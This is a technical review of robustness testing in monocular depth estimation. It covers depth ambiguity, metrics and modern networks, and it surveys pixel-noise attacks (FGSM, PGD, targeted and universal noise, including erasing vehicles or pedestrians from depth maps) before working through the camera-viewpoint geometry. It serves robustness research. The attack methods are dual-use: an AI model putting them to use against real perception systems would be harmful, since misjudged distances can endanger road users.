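# Adversarial camera viewpoints in monocular depth estimation, compared with pixel-noise attacks

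## How a network estimates depth from one photograph

Monocular depth estimation predicts the depth of every pixel in a single photograph, which is the distance from the camera to the visible point, measured along the camera's viewing axis. A neural network takes in the image as a grid of colours and returns a depth map, a second grid with one number per pixel. Robots, augmented-reality devices and programs that generate new views of a scene use these maps. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, note that the task matters most where only one image exists, or where part of the scene does not move relative to the camera, so further images add nothing.

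The error in a network's depth map can change when the camera turns or moves, even if the scene stays the same. An adversarial viewpoint is a camera pose (position and orientation) found by deliberately searching for the largest error. In the better-known pixel-noise attack, the attacker leaves the camera and scene alone and changes the pixel values by small computed amounts. Camera pose can affect the depth estimate because a photograph does not record distance, so the network has to infer it from the image.

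### Why one image does not fix depth

In the simplest model of a camera, a point at sideways position X, height Y and depth Z appears in the image at u = fX/Z and v = fY/Z, where f is the focal length of the lens. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same factor leaves u and v unchanged. A 4 m car at a distance of 20 m therefore appears the same length in the image as a 20 cm toy car at 1 m, and if paint, light and focus match, the two photographs are identical. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, add that the ambiguity can also be local: one image may not show whether a drone in the sky is large and distant or small and close, even when the size of everything else is clear.

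Each pixel shows only the direction of a surface from the camera, not its distance. A surface of the right colour at any depth along that direction would produce the same pixel, so a photograph of a castle can match a photograph of a print of the castle. Wu and colleagues also discuss the Ames room, a trapezoidal room that looks rectangular from one spot. They argue that the trapezoid would be an unreasonable target, because a network that learned to predict it would also predict trapezoids for ordinary rectangular rooms.

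Focal length adds another ambiguity, because a distant camera with a long lens and a nearby camera with a wide lens can show an object at the same size. A photograph often comes without its focal length. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prediction that assumes twice the true focal length. The predicted shape closely matches the true one after a shift along the viewing axis, but the predicted depth values are far off.

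Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, call estimating depth from one photograph "heavily underconstrained", so a network has to rely on visual cues, context and prior knowledge. Doors and cars have typical sizes, parallel edges converge, and texture grows finer with distance. These are regularities of the training photographs rather than laws of optics, and they hold for a new photograph to the extent that it resembles those. Ranftl and colleagues warned that the common datasets of the time showed homogeneous scenes, such as streets in one region or indoor rooms, and that networks trained on them were prone to fail elsewhere. Camera orientation carries the same risk, because a network trained mostly on upright pictures can acquire a gravity prior, the assumption that the ground is at the bottom of the image and the sky or ceiling at the top.

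### What the output numbers mean

Networks differ in what their output values represent. Metric depth is in metres. Depth up to scale gives correct ratios, such as one point being twice as far away as another, but converting it to metres requires multiplying every value by the same unknown factor. Depth up to scale and shift also requires adding an unknown constant, the same for every pixel. Some networks instead predict inverse depth, 1/Z, up to scale and shift, which researchers often call disparity.

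The looser outputs exist because of the training data. Ranftl and colleagues wanted to train one network on many datasets whose depth labels took different forms. Laser scanners give depth in metres. Structure-from-motion, which reconstructs a scene from many overlapping photographs, gives depth up to an unknown scale. Stereo pairs from the web and from 3D films give even less information. A point at depth Z shifts sideways between the two images by fB/Z, where f is the focal length and B is the distance between the cameras. If f and B are unknown, inverse depth is known only up to a scale factor. If one image was also shifted sideways relative to the other in post-production, the same unknown constant is added at every pixel. Ranftl and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict inverse depth, using an objective that ignores both unknowns.

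This worked well across unfamiliar datasets, but *MiDaS v3.1* (2023) notes that such predictions "carry no metric meaning". The *Survey on Monocular Metric Depth Estimation* (2025) says this approach gives up metric precision for generalisation, so the output falls short of what mapping, augmented reality and autonomous driving require. An unknown constant in inverse depth distorts the scene's shape as well as hiding its size. If 0.125 is added to the inverse depths of points at 1, 2, 4 and 8 m, they convert back to distances of about 0.89, 1.6, 2.67 and 4 m. The farthest point moves closer by half its distance, and the nearest by a ninth.

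A fair test of such a network has to remove the unknowns first. This step is alignment: the tester fits a scale s and usually a shift t that bring the prediction as close as possible to the truth, and scores what remains. Ranftl and colleagues give the least-squares version, which picks s and t to minimise

Σᵢ (s·dᵢ + t − dᵢ*)²,

where dᵢ is the prediction at pixel i and dᵢ* the true value, both as inverse depth. The fit needs the true depth. A benchmark has it, while a robot in an unfamiliar corridor does not, so an aligned score measures how well the network recovers the layout of a scene and leaves out errors of overall size. The type of fit can also distort the score.

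### AbsRel and δ1

Two scores recur throughout the literature. AbsRel, the absolute relative error, is the mean over all pixels of |predicted depth − true depth| / true depth, and lower is better. δ1 is the share of pixels whose predicted and true depth differ by a factor below 1.25, and higher is better. Four pixels are enough to show how they behave:

| True depth | Predicted depth | Relative error | Factor between them | Within 1.25? |
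|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.2 m | 0.20 | 1.20 | yes |
| 2 m | 2 m | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 4 m | 3 m | 0.25 | 1.33 | no |
| 8 m | 8 m | 0 | 1.00 | yes |

AbsRel is (0.20 + 0 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.1125, and δ1 is 3/4 = 0.75. If each predicted value had been half as large, AbsRel would be about 0.51 and δ1 would be zero. Doubling the predictions, which is the kind of correction alignment makes, would restore both scores.

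Both scores omit some information about the errors. AbsRel divides by the true depth, so an error of 1 m at 4 m counts as much as one of 25 cm at 1 m. δ1 treats predictions that are off by a factor of 1.33 the same as those off by a factor of 5. Both scores also average over pixels, so if a pedestrian fills 2% of the image and the network places that person at twice the true distance, AbsRel rises by only 0.02.

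How much alignment forgives is visible where a tester scores the same networks both ways. *MoGe-3* (2026) does so for several networks that predict metres, averaging over nine benchmarks that none of the comparisons used for fine-tuning:

| Network | AbsRel after fitting scale and shift | AbsRel in raw metres | δ1 after fitting | δ1 in raw metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 8.1% | 29.0% | 91.3% | 54.0% |
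| UniDepthV2 | 7.0% | 23.7% | 92.8% | 71.2% |
| MoGe-2 | 6.0% | 15.6% | 94.1% | 77.3% |
| MoGe-3 | 5.5% | 15.0% | 94.7% | 82.7% |

The developers made these measurements themselves, and their own network ranks first. Still, every network's AbsRel is 2.6 to 3.6 times higher without alignment than with it. Depth Pro loses the most without alignment, as the share of its pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth falls from more than nine in ten to little more than half.

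### The networks that recur

Research on viewpoint and on pixel noise spans several generations of networks, and results for one do not automatically carry over to the next.

- MiDaS, the network of Ranftl and colleagues, predicts inverse depth up to scale and shift. It established the practice of training on a mixture of datasets and testing on others. Version 3.1 dates from 2023.
- ZoeDepth (2023) extends this line of work to metric depth.
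- Depth Anything V1 (2024) adds a very large stock of unlabelled photographs to the training.
- Depth Anything V2 (2024) brings in synthetic images, whose depth labels are exact.
- Depth Pro (2024) predicts metric depth from high-resolution images, with an encoder that works at several scales.
- UniDepthV2 (2025) predicts metric depth and estimates the camera's focal length along with it.
- MoGe (2024) predicts a 3D position for every pixel, MoGe-2 (2025) adds metric scale, and MoGe-3 (2026) adds a stage that repairs fine detail.
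- VGGT-Ω (2026) takes one or more images and returns a depth map and a camera pose for each.

MoGe-3 starts from the output of MoGe-2 and corrects it in three rounds. According to *MoGe-3*, earlier networks smear thin structures because they mix information between neighbouring pixels in the image, even when one belongs to a fence post and the other to a wall far behind it. The new stage places each pixel in a three-dimensional grid by its row, its column and the logarithm of its current depth estimate, and lets pixels exchange information only when they are close in that grid. It then adjusts the depth and places the pixels again. *MoGe-3* notes that the earlier networks' distortions are easy to miss in a depth map but obvious when the reconstructed scene is viewed from another side.

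Unlike the other networks, VGGT-Ω comes from research on reconstructing scenes from many photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Ω*, describe a transformer that alternates between relating the parts of each image to one another and passing information between images. They trained it on about 4 million annotated scenes and sequences, more than 15 times as many as its predecessor VGGT had, and on 18 million unlabelled videos. Given several views, the network can compare where the same point appears in each, which constrains depth geometrically. Given a single photograph, it has no other view to compare and relies on learned regularities, as the other networks do.

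### How accurate they are in late 2026

Published figures for these networks are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own test images, resolution and alignment. *Spatial Arena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common benchmark, SpatialArena, to make them easier to compare. It scores 52 models on five tasks, from single-image depth to tracking a camera over long recordings, using the same images, alignment rules and metrics for every model. The benchmark contains 23 public datasets with 418,929 images and 30 new scenes. Chen, Yang and colleagues also searched the models' training data for overlap with the test images, and dropped two public datasets from the ranking as a result.

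The new scenes were recorded in museums, stations, streets and gardens with a handheld laser scanner and three cameras. For single-image depth, 1,688 of the camera images are used, from 19 scenes. The laser gives true depth only at scattered points, so a 3D model was fitted to each scene and a dense depth map rendered from it. Only images from the better-reconstructed views were kept, and each was checked by eye.

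The best AbsRel is between 2.4% and 8.0% on the individual public datasets, but 14.2% on the new scenes. Across the 37 models with results on both, the typical error on the new scenes is 3.3 times the error on the public data, so the difference is not due to one weak network. Imperfect reference depth is also unlikely to explain it, because the rendered depth differs from the laser points by only 3.6% on average, though that check covers only places where the laser recorded a return.

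The order of the networks changes too. MoGe-3 has the lowest average error on the public datasets, but its 17.0% error on the new scenes puts it fourth, behind VGGT-Ω (14.2%) and two other multi-view models. Chen and colleagues describe single-image depth as close to saturation on public benchmarks, where the lowest average error among dedicated single-image networks fell only from 5.5% to 4.9% in two years. Their description is fair for coarse accuracy. The best of these networks reaches a δ1 of 96%, meaning that 96% of its pixels are within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, but the share drops to 62% when the permitted factor is 1.03.

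Chen and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to every image before scoring, so all these figures measure layout. Errors in raw metres would be larger, as the comparison in *MoGe-3* suggests. SpatialArena does not include MiDaS, ZoeDepth or either version of Depth Anything. Nugent and colleagues tested all four for robustness in 2025, but the models' accuracy on the new scenes is unknown.

### Gradients and access

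An attacker can use the gradient to find which changes to the input will increase a network's error. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the error grows as that number increases. An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can compute the gradient directly, using the same procedure that developers use in training. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and look at the resulting depth maps, and must find harmful changes by trial and error, often over many queries. White-box access is realistic for networks whose developers publish the weights, while a network inside a commercial product may allow only queries, or not even those. To attack through the viewpoint, the attacker also needs a way to obtain the image that the camera would take from each new pose.

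## Pixel-noise attacks on depth networks

To state the pixel-noise attack precisely, write x for the photograph, D(x) for the network's depth map and y for the true depth. The attacker looks for the noise v that solves

maximise L(D(x + v), y), with |vᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here L measures error, for example as the squared difference averaged over pixels, and i indexes the image's colour values, three for each pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the most the attacker may change any one value. The noise leaves the true depth y unchanged.

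Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255. Some papers give ε on this scale and others as a fraction of the full range. An ε of 8/255, common in recent work, means each value can rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

The attacker also needs to alter the image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker who can't do this would have to change the scene or the camera instead, for example with printed patches. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) uses projected light, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses lens damage.

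### Computing the noise

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, adapted three methods from research on image classification. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL for each colour value and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. In an image with just three colour values, 120, 200 and 64, the error might change by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.002 m for each one-level increase. With a budget of 8 levels, the attacker changes the values to 128, 192 and 72, and the error grows by about 8 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.002) ≈ 0.34 m. The third value has little influence, but changing it does not reduce how far the others can move, because the budget limits each value separately.

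A real image has far more values, so tiny effects can add up. An image of 640 by 192 pixels has 368,640 colour values. Suppose changing any one of them by one level shifts the estimated depth of a car by five millionths of a metre. If all of them move 8 levels in the harmful direction, the shifts sum to 14.7 m. If each moves 8 levels up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is about 2.4 cm. This is why computed noise can do so much more harm than random noise of the same size. The 14.7 m is an extrapolation, since the gradient describes the network accurately only for small changes.

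Because the gradient changes as the image changes, a stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes it each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(D(xₜ), y))).

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. After each step, the clip operation pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. With α = 3 and ε = 8, the first value in the example goes from 120 to 123, 126 and then 129, which the clip reduces to 128. The second goes from 200 to 197 and 194. If the gradient there has changed sign, the next step takes it back up to 197, whereas FGSM would have gone straight to 192. Zhang and colleagues call this method iterative FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related but usually starts from a random point within the budget, and "projected" refers to the clipping. Their third method adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier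 steps.

None of these methods is certain to find the worst noise within the budget, so the error an attack causes is a lower bound on the largest error that permitted noise could cause.

### Untargeted, targeted and universal noise

An untargeted attack, as in the formula at the start, makes the depth map wrong in whatever way raises the error most. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer. To move one object to a chosen depth C and leave the rest of the scene alone, the attacker takes a mask M, equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and minimises

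L(D(x + v), C·M + y·(1 − M)).

The attacker now steps down the gradient instead of up it, to bring the output close to the false depth map.

Both kinds normally require new noise for each image. Universal noise is a single pattern that works across images. The attacker computes it once, by maximising the average error over many training images, and then adds it to other images. It is quicker to use but harder to make effective, since one pattern has to work on every scene.

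### The experiments of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested all three kinds on KITTI, a driving dataset recorded from a car with cameras and a laser scanner. Their four networks differed only in the encoder, the part that turns an image into numerical features. The budget was 16 levels, about 6% of the range, and the iterative attacks took 20 steps of one level. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in metres. Its last column shows the highest error caused by noise made for one of the other three networks.

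| Encoder | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Strongest noise from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 | 10.51 |
| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 11.50 | 37.40 | 11.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 | 16.70 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.70 | 12.54 | 25.25 | 10.18 |

With white-box access, an attack that repeated the step did two to nearly four times as much damage as a single step with the same budget. For the targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues chose cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 m away and set the false depth to 100 m. The average estimate for these objects rose from about 21 m to between 57 and 80 m, depending on the network. In one image, they changed the estimate for a car from 11.4 m to values between 4.4 and 80.8 m while barely changing the estimates around it.

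Universal noise was much weaker. The best pattern that used depth alone raised the RMSE to between 7.2 and 7.5 m on the three networks tested. Patterns that also attacked a second network, which labels the objects in a street scene, raised it to between 8.6 and 9.8 m.

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, studied how precisely an attacker can control the output. Their main target was Monodepth2, a network trained on KITTI stereo pairs that predicts depth in metres. They tried to make it place the whole scene 5% or 10% nearer or farther. When each pixel could change by at most 0.02 (about 5 of 255 levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the output came within 0.5% of all four targets. With a limit of 0.002, or half a level, it still came within about 1% of the 5% targets and 3% of the 10% targets.

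These percentages measure distance from the attacker's target. The false maps were rescaled copies of the network's own clean prediction, so the experiment did not measure error against true depth. Alignment would remove a uniform 10% change before scoring, but the change would still affect a car that brakes based on the raw depth in metres.

Wong and colleagues then used noise to change parts of the predicted scene. To erase a vehicle, they cut it out of the predicted depth map, filled the gap by interpolating from the depth around its outline, and used the result as the target. Noise within the 0.02 limit removed a vehicle from the middle of the road in one image, and cyclists and pedestrians in others. When they allowed noise only on the object, some objects disappeared completely while others lost only their outer parts. Noise only outside the object could also erase parts of it, so the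 network's estimate for an object depends partly on distant regions of the image.

Some false scenes were harder to produce than others. The attacks could move vehicles and vegetation 10% nearer or farther with a remaining error of about 1%, compared with about 6% for people and traffic signs. Turning the predicted street scene upside down was hardest, with an error of about 15% even at the largest noise limit. Wong and colleagues suspected a bias in the network and tested it on street photographs that were upside down. It still predicted near surfaces in the lower half of the image, which now showed sky, consistent with a gravity prior. An indoor network did not have this difficulty, so the effect probably comes from the street data.

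Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, compared six networks trained on KITTI without depth labels. They trained a separate network on more than 45,000 frames to generate universal noise that would disturb both the depth network's internal features and its output. In white-box attacks, noise limited to 1% of the pixel range raised the RMSE by only 1 to 3%. The increase was 25 to 101% at a limit of 5%, and 75 to 234% at 10%.

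At a noise budget of 0.05, these universal patterns did more harm to all six networks than FGSM did, even though FGSM computes new noise for each image. FGSM raised the RMSE by only 7 to 26%. At 0.01, FGSM did more harm to all six. A single-step attack like FGSM is therefore a poor test of robustness at larger budgets. The universal patterns may also have worked partly because nearly every KITTI image shows a road from the same height.

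### Transfer between networks

An attacker without white-box access to the target network can compute noise on a public network and use it against the target. The attack works only if the noise transfers, meaning that it also raises the error of a network it was not computed on.

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, untargeted noise made for one network also harmed others to some extent, and the strongest noise from another network raised the RMSE to between 2.2 and 4 times its normal value. Iterative FGSM did far more damage than one-step FGSM to the network it was made for, but less damage to the other network in nine of the twelve pairings. The extra steps seem to fit the noise to peculiarities of one network. Targeted noise transferred poorly. With momentum, it raised the predicted distance of the chosen objects from about 21 m to 36 m in the best pairing and to between 23 and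 27 m in the others, far short of the 100 m target.

Wong and colleagues found essentially no transfer of their rescaling noise among Monodepth2, its predecessor Monodepth and PackNet, a network with a different architecture. Their result probably differs from that of Zhang and colleagues because they aimed for a precise false scene, which is harder to produce than any large error, and used a noise budget about a third as large. The networks of Zhang and colleagues also shared a decoder and training data, which probably helped the noise transfer. Mathew and colleagues describe their black-box attack as successful, but at a noise limit of 0.05 the transferred noise raised the RMSE by only 2 to 18%.

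An attacker can make a noise pattern more likely to work on several networks by computing it against all of them at once. When Wong and colleagues optimised noise for Monodepth and Monodepth2 together, it worked on each as well as noise made for that network alone. This shows that the two networks share weaknesses, but the attacker must have access to both, and the result does not show how well such noise would work on a third.

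An attacker without the network's weights can work from queries alone. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) tests such an attack on Monodepth2 before adversarial training (retraining on attacked images). The mean depth error was 0.92 m after 5,000 queries, compared with more than 10 m for a white-box attack, which uses the weights, with a limit of 0.1. At least in the tests on this older generation, depth networks are much easier to attack with the weights than without them.

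### Current networks

The networks of 2020 are small by current standards, and most were trained on a single dataset. Newer ones typically start from a large pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images to produce features for many tasks. A smaller component, the head, turns these features into depth estimates. Several groups have attacked networks that consist of DINOv2 and a simple depth head, and their results are the closest substitute for direct tests of the newest depth networks.

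Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, ran two kinds of attack on NYU Depth v2, a dataset of indoor scenes. The first, DepthPGD, computes noise directly from the depth error at each pixel. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024), it had already raised the RMSE above 1 m in every test on the same dataset. The second, their own, ignores the depth head and disrupts the encoder's attention, the weights it uses to relate different parts of the image. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, attacked DINOv2 depth estimation on the same dataset with ten steps of PGD. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 8/255, and the errors are in metres.

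| Attack | Encoder size | RMSE without attack | RMSE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthPGD, in Silva and colleagues | small | 0.49 | 2.60 |
| DepthPGD, in Silva and colleagues | base | 0.46 | 2.74 |
| Attention attack, in Silva and colleagues | small | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Attention attack, in Silva and colleagues | base | 0.46 | 1.35 |
| Ten-step PGD, in Lao and colleagues | base | 0.40 | 0.65 |
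| Ten-step PGD, in Lao and colleagues | large | 0.37 | 0.59 |

With the same budget, DepthPGD multiplied the error by about six for the base encoder, while the attack of Lao and colleagues multiplied it by only 1.6. Lao and colleagues measured a rise in AbsRel from 10.0% to 16.8% for the base encoder and from 9.3% to 16.3% for the large one. The two studies may differ in the depth head, the attack's objective and the number of steps, and neither isolates the cause of the gap. The budget alone is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. The higher figure better indicates how vulnerable this type of network can be, because a weak attack may have missed the harmful noise.

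Lao and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no retraining. It shifts the image by a few pixels in different directions, realigns the resulting features and averages them, so the effects of the noise partly cancel. This undid 19% of the rise in AbsRel for the base encoder and 6% for the large one. The 68% recovery they highlight is for the squared relative error, which gives more weight to large mistakes.

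The attention attack is weaker than DepthPGD but needs less access. It roughly triples the error without using the depth head, so someone who has only the public encoder could harm a product whose head is secret. This would require the product to use the encoder largely unchanged, and further training might reduce the effect. Targeting the encoder's features matters because noise aimed at one task may not harm others. In the examples in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), noise aimed at DINOv2's image labels often left its object outlines almost intact, while noise aimed at the shared features damaged several tasks at once.

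Image changes that aren't designed as attacks can also degrade the depth map. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that everyday edits and distortions, such as JPEG compression and blur, worsened depth estimates built on DINOv2 and similar encoders. An attack study therefore needs to compare its computed noise with random changes to show how much more damage the computed noise does.

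*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares random and adversarial noise on VGGT, the predecessor of VGGT-Ω. The attack is designed to collapse the reconstructed 3D points onto the origin, and the score is the distance between the points that VGGT predicts with and without the noise. For single everyday photographs, random noise scored 0.53 and a universal pattern 0.57, while 20 steps of PGD computed for each scene scored 1.54. With 25 views of an object, the scores were 0.67, 0.66 and 2.00. More views gave no protection, but the attacker altered all of them.

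Universal noise worked on the KITTI networks but failed on VGGT, plausibly because of the variety of scenes. Song and colleagues instead trained a generator that takes in the images and produces suitable noise in one pass. It scored 1.57 on the single photographs and 2.05 on the 25 views. It generated the noise in 50 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for PGD. Wong and colleagues, whose attack took about 12 seconds per frame in 2020, had argued that slow computation was one reason not to fear these attacks in practice. That reason no longer applies if an attacker can train a generator in advance, which took Song and colleagues about 20 days on one graphics card.

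The noise had a reported signal-to-noise ratio of 29.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 levels per colour value. This is stronger than the noise in *Beyond Classification* (2025), which attacks DINOv2 with a budget of 3/255, at around 40 decibels or about 2.5 levels. Song and colleagues also show damaged depth maps, but their scores compare the 3D points with the clean prediction, so they cannot be converted to AbsRel.

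Direct tests of computed pixel noise on Depth Anything, Depth Pro or MoGe are hard to find, and so are tests of transfer between them. Given the results for DINOv2 and VGGT, white-box noise would probably work on these networks too. The size of the errors is uncertain, because these networks trained on far more varied depth data than the simple DINOv2 heads did. Transfer is even harder to predict. Similar encoders could make it easier than it was in 2020, but each network's further training changes the features that the noise would have to disturb.

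## What a camera movement changes in the image and in the true depth

Unlike pixel noise, a camera movement changes the true depth map as well as the image, so a tester has to work out the new true depth before scoring the network's prediction.

### Camera pose and projection

A camera pose consists of a 3 × 3 rotation matrix R and three translation numbers t. Together they convert a point P from the coordinates of the room to those of the camera:

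P_camera = RP + t.

In the camera's coordinates, X points right, Y down and Z forward along the viewing axis, so Z is the point's depth. If the camera is at position C in the room, t = −RC. The point appears in the image at u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z, measured from the image centre.

The focal length f must be in pixels for u and v to be in pixels. MIT's *Camera Modeling and Calibration* computes it in two ways for a phone camera. The specifications list a 5.7 mm lens and a 7.6 mm sensor with 4,032 pixels across it, so f = 5.7 × 4,032/7.6 = 3,024 pixels. A photograph of a 20 cm chessboard at a distance of 31 cm, in which the board is 2,002 pixels wide, gives 3,103 pixels. The examples below use f = 500 pixels and an image 1,000 pixels wide, which gives a horizontal field of view of 90°.

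In matrix form, a pixel is p = (u, v, 1), and the matrix K multiplies the first two coordinates of a point by f. Singh, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Camera-Controlled Novel View Synthesis at Inference Time*, use three steps to find where a pixel goes when the camera moves. They lift it to a 3D point with its depth, Z·K⁻¹p, convert that point to the new camera's coordinates, and project it again with K. If R and t now stand for the change from the old camera to the new one, and Z′ is the new depth, the three steps combine into

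(Z′/Z) p′ = KRK⁻¹p + Kt/Z.

On the right-hand side, the depth Z appears only in the term with t, so where a point lands in the new image depends on its depth only if the camera changes position.

### Turning the camera

When a camera turns about its optical centre, the point where all its lines of sight meet, t is zero. The matrix KRK⁻¹ alone then maps the old image to the new one. This map is a homography, which keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. MIT CSAIL's *Manual panorama stitching from multiple views* explains intuitively why the map doesn't depend on depth. All points along one line of sight land on the same pixel. A rotation turns the whole line, so its points still share a pixel afterwards, whatever their distances.

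With f = 500 pixels, 1° of yaw shifts the image centre by 500 × tan 1° ≈ 8.7 pixels. The shift grows towards the sides because the image is flat. For a small angle Ω in radians, McGill's *Image motion seen by moving camera* (2009) gives the shift as fΩ(1 + (u/f)²), which is 10.9 pixels halfway to the edge and 17.5 at the edge. Pitch does the same with the axes exchanged. Roll moves each point along a circle around the centre, by 4.4 pixels per degree at a radius of 250 pixels.

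Collins's *Panoramic Mosaicing* compares a rotating camera to a small window that slides over one fixed panorama. Near and far objects don't shift relative to each other (there is no parallax), and no surface comes out from behind another. Reflections also stay in place, because the light arriving along each line of sight doesn't change. New content can enter only at the border. After a 10° turn to the left, a strip about 150 pixels wide at the middle row appears on the left, and one of the same width disappears on the right.

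A program can therefore compute the view from a turned camera using a single photograph, without a 3D model. Apart from the missing border and a little blur from resampling, the result is exact. *3DRot* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers of 3D vision systems neglected this method because they mistakenly believed it required the scene's depth.

Researchers handle the empty border left by a rotation in different ways. Yang and colleagues enlarge the canvas, so the outline of the picture changes with the angle. *Camera Pose Matters* (Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes, 2020) fills the gap with mirrored image content and leaves those pixels out of the depth error. Both methods suit training better than testing, because a network could react to the odd border instead of the rotation. *Can Single-View Mesh Reconstruction Generalize to Robot Camera Rotation?* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues,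 2026) avoids the gap by cutting 56.9° views out of photographs that cover 98.1°. A view turned by 20° reaches 48.5° from the original axis, just inside the 49° that the photograph covers on each side.

Real cameras seldom rotate exactly about their optical centre. Zhan and colleagues also tested a camera on a robot's wrist, and describe its rotation as only approximately centred. If the optical centre is 10 cm in front of the pivot, a 10° turn also moves it about 1.7 cm sideways. With f = 500 pixels, this shifts a point 2 m away by roughly 4 extra pixels and a point 20 m away by roughly 0.4, so the turn causes a small amount of parallax.

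### Moving the camera

If the camera moves sideways by a distance T without turning, each point in the image shifts the opposite way by fT/Z. A 5 cm move shifts a point at 2 m by 500 × 0.05/2 = 12.5 pixels and a point at 20 m by 1.25 pixels, a difference called parallax. A forward move of T shifts each point away from the image centre by about T/Z times its distance from the centre, so a point at the centre stays where it is.

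Parallax also uncovers hidden surfaces, an effect called disocclusion. Suppose a post stands 2 m from the camera, in front of a wall 20 m away from the camera. When the camera moves 5 cm to the right, the post shifts 12.5 pixels to the left in the image and the wall only 1.25. A strip of wall 11.25 pixels wide comes into view to the right of the post, and an equally wide strip disappears to the left. At 20 m, that width corresponds to 45 cm of wall, nine times the distance the camera moved.

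The original photograph contains no information about the colour or depth of that strip, so Zhao and colleagues limited their synthetic views to rotations. Singh and colleagues do move the camera, using depth estimated by a network, and fill the larger holes with an image generator. This is reasonable for making videos but risky for testing a depth network, because both the estimated depth and the generated surfaces could be wrong, and their errors would count against the network being tested. A trustworthy test of translation needs a 3D model of the scene or a second photograph with measured depth.

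A flat scene is an exception. MIT's *Homographies* shows that two views of a plane are related by a homography even if the camera has moved between them, because the plane's position determines the depth of every point. A tester who knows the plane's distance and tilt can therefore warp a photograph of a bare wall or an empty road to a new camera position. The warp is wrong for anything that stands out from the plane.

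### How the true depth map changes

Depth runs along the viewing axis, so turning the camera changes the depth of points that have not moved. Take a point 2 m to the right and 4 m ahead. After the camera turns 10° to the left, its depth is

Z′ = 4 cos 10° − 2 sin 10° ≈ 3.59 m.

It is now 2.66 m to the right, so its straight-line distance from the camera is still 4.47 m. In the image it moves from 250 to about 371 pixels right of the centre. For a left turn by an angle θ, the ratio of new to old depth is

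Z′/Z = cos θ − (u/f) sin θ,

where u is the point's old position. The ratio doesn't contain Z, so a tester who knows the angle and the focal length can correct any point's depth by the right percentage without knowing how far away it is.

The table follows two points that both appear 250 pixels to the right of the centre, one at a depth of 2 m and the other at 20 m.

| Camera movement | Image shift, point at 2 m | Image shift, point at 20 m | Depth change, point at 2 m | Depth change, point at 20 m |
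|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw, 1° to the left | 11 pixels | 11 pixels | −1.8 cm | −18 cm |
| Roll, 1° | 4.4 pixels | 4.4 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cm to the right | 12.5 pixels | 1.25 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cm forward | 6.4 pixels | 0.6 pixels | −5 cm | −5 cm |

Rolling the camera keeps the viewing axis fixed, so the depth map only rotates within the image. Moving the camera sideways also preserves each point's depth, but it rearranges the map because near points shift further than distant ones.

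A tester who kept the old depth map after a yaw would record errors the network did not make. Suppose a flat wall fills the view and every pixel has a true depth of 4 m. After the camera turns 10° to the left, the true depth runs from 4.93 m at the left edge to 3.45 m at the right. A perfect prediction, scored in raw metres against the old map, would get an AbsRel of about 9%. δ1 would still be 1, since no pixel is off by a factor of more than 1.23. In a cluttered room the false error could be much larger, because many pixels would now show a different object.

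Cropping can introduce a similar mistake into training data. Zhao and colleagues criticise the common practice of cutting a random region from a training photograph and copying its depth values. If the crop is centred on the point in the example, the copied depth is still 4 m, but if a camera turned to face the point, the point's depth would be 4.47 m, the full straight-line distance. The copied depth values are correct for a camera whose viewing axis passes far from the middle of the crop, but a network given only the crop has no direct way to detect this offset.

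### What a perfect estimator would do

After a pure rotation, each value in a perfect estimator's depth map would move to the pixel given by KRK⁻¹ and be multiplied by Z′/Z for its line of sight. Equivalently, if a tester converted both depth maps to 3D points and rotated the second set back by the known angle, the two sets would coincide wherever the views overlap.

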